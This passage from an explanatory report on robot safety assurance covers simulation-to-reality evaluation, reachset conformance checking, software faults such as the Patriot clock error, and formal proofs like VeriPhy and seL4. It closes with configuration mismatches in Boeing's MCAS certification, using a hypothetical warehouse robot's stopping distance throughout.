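A condition left out of testing can matter even if it arises during only a small part of the day. Suppose that 2% of the warehouse's 200 daily encounters happen on a dusty loading dock, and that the robot fails to stop every time there. It would touch someone 1,460 times a year, and no number of successful stops elsewhere could rule this out.

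### How well simulation predicts physical trials

A maker can simulate encounters that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to stage. A conventional simulator calculates motion from equations for mass, friction and contact. Some newer ones use a neural network trained on video. The network takes an image of the scene and the robot's planned movements, and generates what the cameras would see next. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one such system. The team edited hazards into the simulated scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour and then reproduced examples of it on a real robot.

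To check whether a simulator is accurate, researchers run the same controllers on the same tasks in simulation and in reality and compare their success rates. They commonly report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, or the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that a correlation of scores is not enough because it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks controllers correctly. Researchers therefore also calculate the mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, they find the largest real difference in performance between it and any controller that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these differences. Swapping two controllers that perform almost equally therefore raises the average only slightly.

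These measures can all be perfect even when the predicted success rates are wrong. Suppose three controllers succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of physical trials but 60%, 50% and 40% of simulated ones. Both correlations are 1 and there are no ranking errors, although every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. A developer could still use the simulation to pick the best of the three controllers, but it would mislead a buyer who needs to know how often one robot will fail. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated evaluation for surgical robots, also uses the mean bias error, which is the average difference between the simulated and real rates (simulated minus real).

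Some recent papers report very high correlations between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) simulated the trials behind a public ranking of eight controllers and reached a Pearson correlation of 0.989, using 100 hours of graphics processor time. The agreement improved with more trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for three tasks. Evidence for a simulator can also be very limited. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on only one task, placing a carrot on a plate, with three controllers. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

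*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is more useful to a buyer because it compares existing simulators and reports the conditions separately. The researchers tested five learned controllers on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical trials. The average Spearman correlations between simulated and real rankings were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. One simulator reproduced the real ranking exactly when the researchers changed the wording of the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed visual conditions such as blur, contrast and the colour of the light. A simulator can therefore have a good average correlation and still fail in the condition that matters to the buyer. With only five controllers, a random ranking would also reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about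 12% of the time.

In the same study, unfamiliar objects harmed the controllers most on the real robots, followed by changed layouts. Only the simulator with the best average ranking reproduced this pattern. Briefly training the controllers on data from that simulator raised the simulator's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. This extra training may help researchers compare designs, but it slightly alters the controller being simulated, which is a drawback when predicting how one particular robot will behave.

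Simulators can underestimate or overestimate a robot's real success rate, so buyers cannot apply a standard correction. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, simulated success rates were lower than those in more than 1,600 physical trials, although the simulator ranked the controllers well. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. Overestimates are the more dangerous error when someone uses the result to approve a robot.

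These studies measure how well robots handle objects, so they give little information about how a loaded robot brakes on dusty concrete. The warehouse robot's maker would have to compare simulated and measured stopping distances for several loads and floors. If the simulator uses the test hall's friction and delay, it will calculate 0.675 m every time.

### Conformance checking

Engineers can prove that a robot will always stop in time, but only for a mathematical model of the robot. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, point out that the model and the real system must conform before such results carry over. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a survey by Roehm and other colleagues, compares several definitions of conformance. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification,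 Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, use one called reachset conformance, which requires every recorded motion to fall within the set of motions that the model allows. For the warehouse robot, the check could work as follows:

1. Engineers write a model with bounded disturbances. They might assume a delay between 0.20 and 0.25 seconds and a deceleration between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s².
2. They record the real robot's motions, along with its starting state and the commands it received.
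3. For each recording, they calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the model allows at each moment. Stops from 1.5 m/s can take between 0.675 m and 0.825 m in this model.
4. They check whether the recorded motion stays inside the set throughout. Suppose one stop, on a damp patch, takes 0.87 m. It falls outside.
5. They widen the bounds until the recording fits. Reducing the minimum deceleration to 2.2 m/s² raises the longest possible stop to 0.89 m.

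The engineers try to widen the bounds as little as possible, because a model that allows almost any motion is useless for proving anything. The adjusted model covers all the recordings, and the robot in it still stops within 0.9 m.

Formally, y_m(t) must lie in R_m(t) for every recorded test m and every time t during the test, where y is the measured motion and R is the reachable set. This requirement covers only the conditions the engineers recorded. If they never tested the dusty loading dock, the procedure would not reveal that the robot decelerates there at only 1.5 m/s². Their proof of a 0.89 m maximum would still be correct for the model, but the real robot would need 1.20 m. If they did record a stop on the dock, they would have to widen the bounds so far that the proof failed, and they would then know that the robot must go more slowly or react sooner.

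Liu and colleagues encountered this problem on a robot arm with six joints. They took about 33 minutes of recorded motion and treated every measuring instant as the start of a new test. This gave them 497,880 test cases for each joint, though the cases overlap so heavily that they are far less varied than that many separate tests would be. The team then fitted several models, some with the delay in sending commands and measurements and some without it, and used each to calculate the best controller settings.

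The settings calculated from models without the delay were so aggressive that they made the real arm unstable. Those models had conformed to the first recordings, but the recordings did not contain the motions that the new settings caused. Models with the delay predicted the instability, so the settings calculated from them avoided it. Liu and colleagues explain that this kind of conformance does not guarantee that the robot will be stable whenever the model is. They also note that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator. Their solution is to run the arm with each new controller, record it again and repeat the calculation if any motion falls outside the model's predictions.

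*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the method to tasks in which a robot touches objects, by fitting the different stages of contact separately. This lets engineers model more kinds of motion, but they still have to record examples of each.

### Comparing formal, simulated and physical evidence

Different methods leave out different things, so disagreements between their results can reveal mistakes. Webster and colleagues use this in a procedure they call corroborative verification and validation, which combines a formal model, a simulator and physical trials. A program called a model checker can examine every sequence of events that the formal model allows. The simulator includes more physical detail but covers only a sample of cases, and physical trials are the most realistic but the fewest in number.

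Their robot, BERT 2, held out an object and was supposed to let go only when its sensors detected that the person was looking at it, had a hand on it and was pulling. The team set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a laboratory. The three methods initially gave very different success rates:

| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
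| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Physical trials | 88% (88 of 100) | Not repeated |

The formal model's first result would have met the factory target, but the model assumed that the robot never dropped anything. In the simulator, the robot often dropped the object. The simulator exaggerated this fault. When the team tested the real hand separately, it dropped the object in three of 100 attempts. Of the 12 failures in the trials with volunteers, seven occurred because the robot did not detect the person's pull, three because it lost track of the object, and two because it dropped the object.

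The researchers then put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model, and its result hardly changed. The reason was a less obvious mistake in the model, which let the sensors try again until time ran out even though the measured rates were for complete handovers. When the team allowed each sensor one reading per handover, the model's success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding drops and a software crash lowered it to 88.0%. The crash had occurred once in 500 simulated runs and never in the physical trials. A fault that rare would not appear at all in about four out of five sets of 100 trials.

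The final agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The team had adjusted the simulator, partly by trial and error, to match the physical trials, and had copied failure rates from those trials into the formal model. Both were therefore likely to produce a figure near 88%. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. The ±0.1% in their reported average of 87.9% describes how closely the methods agree. The 100 physical trials alone are compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 94%. That whole range is below the factory target, so the robot probably fails it. A better test would be whether the corrected models can predict the results of new trials, perhaps with volunteers who have not practised.

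The other requirements provide a partial check, because the team did not adjust the models to make those results agree. The robot broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 physical trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones, so the fault also appeared in simulation, but less often. Each method also had gaps. Every volunteer was ready to take the object, so the physical trials could not show whether the robot would release it too soon. The simulated person was always ready too. In the 53 runs that the simulator counted as passing this requirement, the sensors had wrongly indicated that the person wasn't ready, and the robot kept hold of the object. The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, although real people did. The formal model did not include speeds or distances.

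All three methods can still omit the same condition if nobody thinks of it. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) warn that agreement between methods may not be enough for systems that work in very varied conditions. They recommend continuing the checks during operation. For the warehouse robot, this could include a runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions.

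## Software faults that tests miss and what formal proof can exclude

A robot can pass thousands of realistic tests and still contain a software fault that none of them triggered. Software doesn't wear out, so such a fault has usually been present since release. The faults that survive testing tend to depend on exact timing, how long the robot has been running, a rare combination of inputs, or how several programs work together.

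### Why some faults rarely show

Robots run many programs at once, and the order in which they act can depend on timing differences of millionths of a second. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner program updates the direction and then the distance of the nearest person 50 times a second, with one microsecond between the two. A controller that reads the values in that gap combines the new direction with the old distance. The gaps add up to 50 microseconds in every second, so a reading has a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling in one. If each encounter depends on one critical reading, and a wrong one leads to contact, the robot will touch someone three or four times a year. Even so, 3,000 test encounters have an 86% chance of missing the fault. Engineers who add logging to find the fault may also make it disappear, because the logging changes the timing.

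Other faults appear only after a program has been running for a long time. A program may fail to release a little memory after each task and eventually run out. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, and a program that then subtracts an earlier reading from a later one can get a nonsensical result. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to switch off the electrical power of Boeing 787s at regular intervals, because a software counter in the generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and the aircraft could lose all AC power. A maker that switches its test robots off every evening will never see such a fault, however many encounters it stages.

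Testers cannot try every input. A braking routine that takes a speed and a distance, each stored in 32 bits, has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take 585 years. Testers therefore choose a sample and assume that the routine behaves similarly for neighbouring values, which is usually true.

Faults can also lie between programs that work correctly on their own. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such faults in software built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages. They identified 364 interaction bugs from 1,402 closed bug reports in ten active projects, and analysed a random sample of 121. About a fifth of the sample came from mistakes in how developers had connected the programs. A typing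 error in the name of a message channel, for example, can leave a program waiting for data that never arrives. They also cite a robot whose control module crashed when the user interface sent it a cancel request. The robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

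When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a window around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20).

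The clock therefore lost 0.1 × 2^−20 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds, with each tick. After 8 hours and 288,000 ticks, the error was 0.0275 seconds. After 100 hours and 3.6 million ticks, it was 0.3433 seconds. The table gives GAO's figures for the clock and the range gate. Israeli users had measured a 20% shift after 8 hours, and the other percentages follow in proportion.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
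|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | about 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A Patriot could no longer track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its range gate had shifted about five times as far. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s, but at the 3,750 miles per hour GAO quotes elsewhere, the shift at Dhahran would be about 575 metres, which agrees with Skeel's "more than half a kilometer".

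The rounding error alone would hardly have mattered. The prediction uses the time between two radar pulses, and if both clock times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. But Skeel reports that programmers adapting the 20-year-old software to ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine without inserting it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. On this account, an incomplete improvement made a harmless imprecision dangerous, much as Littlewood and Strigini warned that fixes can.

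The fault barely showed in short runs. The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours at one location, and every restart set the clock back to zero. A one-hour test would have shifted the range gate by 7 metres. In the Gulf, the Army left batteries in permanent positions and kept them running, which was outside the conditions they were designed for.

The result was foreseeable without a 100-hour test. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so 20% after 8 hours means 50% after 20. GAO found that Army officials received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack but never used it to work out when the system would stop tracking. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries continuously for 8 hours or more. On 21 February, the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without stating how long that was. A restart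 took 60 to 90 seconds and would have fixed the problem for several hours. The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Skeel adds that people seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so correct software might not have saved the barracks.

A buyer of the warehouse robot can ask how long the test robots ran without a restart and restart the delivered one at least that often. This takes a few minutes a day and prevents faults that appear only after a longer run.

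### What studies of robot bugs found

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, examined 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that more than a million vehicles use. Only 10 of the bugs depended on particular physical hardware, 13 on events happening at the same time, and 22 on surroundings such as wind, although the researchers had expected most bugs to need such complicated circumstances. In one case, a missing statement in the code meant that a command to release a drone's parachute also started a motor test. A simulator can expose such a mistake in seconds if somebody thinks of sending that command to a drone that isn't flying. The project had 35 test cases for its 15,000-line copter controller and four for its ground vehicles.

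More bugs depended on the software's settings than on the robot's surroundings. Of the 228 bugs, 81 appeared only with particular options chosen when building the software or particular values set later. A maker that runs all 3,000 encounters with one settings file could miss all of these bugs, and the warehouse may need a different file.

*Crashing simulated planes is cheap* makes a good case for more simulation, but simple bugs may predominate in its findings partly because of how the researchers looked for bugs. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier for users to report and for developers to fix. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* supports that doubt. It examined bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used autopilot, and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. When the researchers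 simulated such bugs, they found that the projects' records understated how common the bugs were and how much harm they did.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) classified 499 bugs from 16,851 code changes in two open-source systems for driverless cars, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Wrongly implemented algorithms caused 27.86% of the bugs, and developers changed 104 lines of code on average to correct one. Incorrect configuration caused another 27.25%. Configuration here mainly means the files for building and installing the software, and more than half of these bugs prevented a successful build, so they posed no danger to pedestrians. About 28% of all the bugs directly affected driving, most often by disturbing the car's speed, its planned path or its position in the lane.

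Only 4.21% of the bugs involved memory misuse or concurrency (coordinating activities that run at the same time). Garcia and colleagues infer from this that such errors are probably infrequent. Another explanation is that people rarely catch them, since developers have little to report about a fault that appears once in 20,000 encounters.

Newer collections are larger or easier to reuse, but they have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware. *ROBUST* (Timperley, 2024) describes 221 bugs from seven ROS systems and provides a copy of each faulty version that other researchers can run. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 885 bugs from 80 projects in which AI agents control robots. Eight of the 18 causes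 it identifies are specific to such robots and mostly concern the agent's reasoning and decisions.

Liao and colleagues kept a bug only if they could reproduce it or if the report documented how to do so with images or video. Chen and colleagues dropped bugs that had no available fix. These rules are sensible for a reliable dataset, but they exclude faults such as a robot lurching once and never again. The studies therefore give makers good reason to simulate more command sequences and settings, but they don't show how many rare faults remain.

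### A proof of the stopping rule

A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical argument that a model or program has a stated property, given stated assumptions. It can cover every case at once, including those that would take 585 years to test. The rule "never move faster than the speed from which you can stop" is simple enough to prove by hand.

The model describes a robot that drives in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. D is the distance between them, v is the robot's speed, and b is the deceleration that the brakes always achieve. The robot measures D again at least every T seconds. At each measurement, it may keep its speed only if

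vT + v²/(2b) < D

and otherwise it brakes. The left side is the familiar stopping distance, with T as the delay. With T = 0.3 seconds and b = 1.5 m/s², the rule allows the full speed of 1.5 m/s when the person is more than 1.20 m away, about 1.25 m/s at 0.9 m, and about 0.85 m/s at 0.5 m.

The proof must show that the robot never reaches the person, which means that the distance D between them stays above 0. The usual method is to find a stronger statement that is true at the start and stays true whatever the robot does. Here that statement is D > v²/(2b), where v is the robot's speed and b is its braking deceleration. It means that the robot still has room to stop, and it holds at the start if the robot is at rest some distance from the person.

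Suppose that at some moment the robot's distance to the person, D, is greater than its braking distance, v²/(2b). If the robot keeps its speed v for a time t, no longer than T, the distance to the person shrinks to D − vt, which is at least D − vT. The robot has just checked that D − vT is greater than v²/(2b), so it still has room to brake. If it brakes for a time t instead, its speed falls to v − bt and its braking distance falls to v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2. The distance to the person falls by the same amount, to D − vt + bt²/2, so the robot still has room to brake.

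These two steps cover any number of measurements in any order, at every speed and distance. They also cover a robot that runs for 100 hours, because the argument doesn't depend on how long it has been running. If the robot can also speed up, the proof needs extra terms, and if it can turn, the proof needs many more cases. People make mistakes in long case analyses, so engineers have a program check each step.

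In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017), Mitsch, Ghorbal, Vogelbacher and Platzer proved several such rules for robots that steer among obstacles that may move. No robot can prevent a person from walking into it, so for moving obstacles they proved what they call passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is standing still. On a data sheet, "proved collision-free" may mean only passive safety.

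### From the proved rule to the installed program

In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian roadmap for robotics, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) distinguish an algorithm from the software that implements it and recommend testing whether the software has the algorithm's properties. The proof above is for an algorithm that calculates with exact numbers, but a computer stores each number in a limited number of bits.

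Suppose a programmer stores speed in millimetres per second as a 16-bit number, whose largest value is 65,535. At full speed, the speed squared is 2,250,000, which doesn't fit, so the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 65,536, which is 21,776. The program then calculates a braking distance of about 7 millimetres instead of 750. A test at full speed would expose this mistake immediately, but smaller errors, such as the Patriot's rounding error, can go undetected much longer.

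VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan, Mitsch, Myreen and Platzer presented in 2018, closes this gap for controllers like the one above. An engineer first proves the model safe in KeYmaera X, a proof program for systems that combine software and physical motion. From the model, VeriPhy derives the conditions a command must satisfy and generates a small program to check them. If another controller, perhaps an unproved one, proposes a command that fails the check, the program substitutes a safe one such as braking. It stores each uncertain quantity as a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards, so rounding can make the robot stop too early but never too late. A verified compiler turns the program into machine instructions, and the proofs connect those instructions to the original model. VeriPhy's designers tried it on a small wheeled robot.

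A faulty compiler can ruin correct source code. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does only what the source code allows. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, found by testing with randomly generated programs. The errors found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. About six years of processor time found no wrong output from the parts it did cover. This is some of the best evidence that proof removes faults that ordinary testing misses. The guarantee holds only if the source code has no undefined operations, such as reading past the end of an array, and nobody has tampered with the compiler.

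A correct braking program can still fail if another program on the same computer overwrites its memory. The kernel, the central part of an operating system, is supposed to prevent this. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the C code of seL4, a small kernel, follows its specification. Later proofs showed that seL4 keeps programs apart as its configuration requires, and in 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the argument to the compiled machine instructions. On seL4, the warehouse robot's map display could crash or fall under an attacker's control without altering the braking program's data. The main proof does not cover how long operations take, so engineers need separate evidence that the braking program will run on time.

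Such proofs take a lot of work. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its first proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Apollo had 323,624 lines of C and C++ when Garcia and colleagues counted them, about 37 times as many. Even if effort grew only in proportion to code size, proving all of Apollo would take about 740 person-years, and its developers would have to redo the proof wherever they changed the code. Makers therefore do better to put the safety rule in a small program, prove that program correct, and isolate it from the rest of the software.

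The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 and other components that they had proved or generated by methods that rule out common errors. In *The HACMS Program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report that professional attackers had compromised the vehicles before this work. Afterwards, the attackers failed to disrupt the helicopter's flight, although they knew the design and started with control of one non-critical part of its computer.

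A few failed attacks alone would be weak evidence, for the same reason that a few clean encounters are. They are stronger evidence here because the proofs already implied that the attacks would fail, and the attackers were in effect looking for assumptions that did not hold. The engineers had not verified every program on board, but they had arranged the system so that flight did not depend on the unverified ones.

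### What a proof assumes

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so anyone relying on the proof also needs evidence that the assumptions hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) examined three programs whose developers had proved the central protocol correct, and found 16 bugs. They came from mistaken assumptions about other software and from errors in the specifications and verification tools, and none was in the proved protocols. These programs ran on ordinary computer networks, whereas a proof about a robot also depends on assumptions about the physical world.

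The stopping rule depends on the processor carrying out each instruction correctly. A worn memory chip can change a stored number, and no proof about the program prevents that. Manufacturers address such faults with measures such as error-correcting memory or two processors that compare results.

The rule also depends on an accurate value of D. If the scanner overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the robot may be only 1.10 m from the person when it calculates 1.20 m. It then drives 0.45 m before braking and hits the person at about 0.55 m/s. An engineer can allow for this by subtracting the largest expected error from every measurement and repeating the proof. The figure for the largest error comes from tests of the scanner, and the buyer has to decide whether to believe it. This allowance does not help if the scanner misses the person altogether.

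The physical model must also be right. The proof assumes that a person stands still and that the brakes slow the robot at 1.5 m/s² on every floor and with every load. Conformance checks support that figure only for the floors and loads that engineers recorded.

A proof can be correct but use the wrong specification, and that mistake is hard to notice. A robot proven never to touch a person could still drop its load on someone's foot, or never move. Engineers can guard against some of these gaps by proving a second property, for example that the robot reaches its destination if the aisle stays clear, and by asking warehouse workers to read the specification. No calculation can establish that the specification lists everything people care about.

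These assumptions are easier to examine than a general claim that the robot is safe. A maker who supplies a proof should be able to state them in a page or two, and the buyer can then look for evidence that each one holds. If the maker can't state them, the proof is of little use to anyone outside the company.

### Proofs about decisions

Many robots have a component that chooses what to do next, such as whether to wait, turn back or call for help. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster propose proving properties of that component separately. They write the component as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and leave steering and motor control to other software. A model checker then examines every combination of beliefs the agent could have and every sequence of choices it could make.

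The proposal is to prove what the robot will choose given its beliefs, because nobody can prove what will happen in the physical world. An engineer may be able to show that the warehouse robot never chooses to drive on while it believes someone is in its path, but she cannot show that it will never hit anyone. If the component uses 12 yes-or-no beliefs, there are only 4,096 combinations at any moment, and a computer can check them all quickly. Sequences of choices multiply the number of cases, though far less than a full description of positions and speeds would.

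If a buyer's robot has such a proof and hits somebody, either its beliefs were false or its motors did not carry out its choice, so the investigation can start with the sensors and the brakes. The proof also supports intrinsic trust, because it concerns the robot's reasons for acting. Developers can obtain it only if they write the decisions as explicit rules. Even then, a component that reliably makes the right choice given its beliefs is still dangerous when those beliefs are false.

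Some recent robots take instructions in ordinary language, and a language model writes the specification that the planner must satisfy. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at Brown University, notes that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction. One of his formulas requires the robot to visit the kitchen and, at that time or later, the fridge. It reads like "first the kitchen, then the fridge", but it also permits a visit to the fridge before the kitchen. If the person meant that the robot must not go to the fridge first, a planner could produce a plan that provably satisfies the formula but breaks the instruction.

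Quartey concludes that such a plan is correct only relative to the specification, the objects the robot has matched with the words, and the model of what each action does. Any of these can be wrong. If the robot fails to detect a person in an aisle, a planner that treats unlisted facts as false will treat the aisle as empty. A command to close the gripper is not evidence that the gripper is holding anything. Quartey's system displays the specification and the chosen objects for someone to inspect before the robot moves. This helps if the person can read them, which, judging by the kitchen formula, may take more than a quick glance.

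### How far proofs about neural networks reach

A learned controller has no rules to read, but it is still a mathematical function, so in principle engineers can prove properties of it. Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has two possible states, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of states, far too many to examine separately.

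Verification programs avoid most of these cases by calculating with ranges. If an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for the network's output. This range is often much too wide, because the calculation ignores how units depend on one another. For example, if two units both output the same x between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but simple range arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. To narrow the range, programs split the inputs into smaller ranges or track the dependence, which takes more time.

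*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) applied an exact method to an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 neural networks, each with 300 units and five numerical inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The paper proved, for instance, that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. For another property, the proof failed because the program found an input that produced the wrong advice, which gave developers a specific case to correct.

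Tools have improved greatly since then. In the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, they now handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. For those networks, however, the property to be proved is usually that slight changes to the pixels of one particular image do not change the classification. A person who crouches or puts on a dark coat changes the pixels far more than that. Developers would like to prove that the network detects every person, but nobody can write down mathematically which images contain one, a problem that faster computers will not solve.

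Rounding can also make a formal guarantee fail. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that it could not. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounded its results.

The models that now control some robots directly from camera images and spoken instructions can have billions of weights, and published proofs fall far short of covering their behaviour in a real building. Quartey describes one response, in which learned skills predict, along with each movement, which conditions will hold as the robot carries it out, such as whether it has grasped an object. A planner can use these predictions to detect that a task has gone wrong, but Quartey stresses that they do not independently measure success.

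A more practical design for the warehouse robot leaves the learned controller unproved and puts a small proved program between it and the motors, as VeriPhy does. The learned controller can then choose any route, and the proved program brakes whenever the stopping rule requires it. This protects people only if the proved program receives the correct distance to them. If that distance comes from the learned person detector, the proof depends on the component that nobody could verify. A laser scanner is a better source because it measures distance directly, but one mounted at ankle height will not detect someone leaning into the aisle from a shelf.

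## Whether the robot delivered is the version that was tested

A test report or a proof is evidence about one version of a robot's software running with particular settings on particular hardware, a combination engineers call a configuration. A maker can deliver a different configuration because of a process flaw, a mistake in how people record changes, build software or install it.

The tests may also have been run against an older specification. Suppose the maker tests the warehouse robot at up to 1.2 m/s and later raises the specified top speed to 1.5 m/s. The maker can still truthfully say that the robot passed every test. A buyer will notice the problem only by comparing the revision number on the test report with the one on the current specification.

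Official investigators have described such flaws in detail for an airliner, a share-trading program and a diesel car. These are not robots, but all three involved software that acted without waiting for a person's approval, and in each case people relied on evidence that did not match how the software behaved in service. Robot makers can make the same mistakes because they also have to keep settings, documents and installed copies consistent.

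### Boeing's change to MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushes it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

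The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing changed MCAS during development. In July 2015, revision B of Boeing's requirements sheet let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, and revision D raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft a year later.

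Some of the paperwork still described the weaker version of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments as MCAS changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing never sent the FAA documents detailing the increase in power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports from the same investigation that some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, less powerful MCAS, because Boeing was still updating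 it. Those tests therefore did not cover the version Boeing intended to sell.

Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. Boeing also considered how the change affected safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviewed the analysis, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and that Boeing continued to classify it as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

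In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

A record of every document and test that used the 0.6-degree limit would have exposed the mismatch. When Boeing changed the limit, it could have marked them all as out of date until someone revised or repeated them. Boeing's former chief project engineer told the House committee that the certification plans would have to be updated after such a change. Comparing the software on each test aircraft with the planned release would also have flagged the late flight tests.

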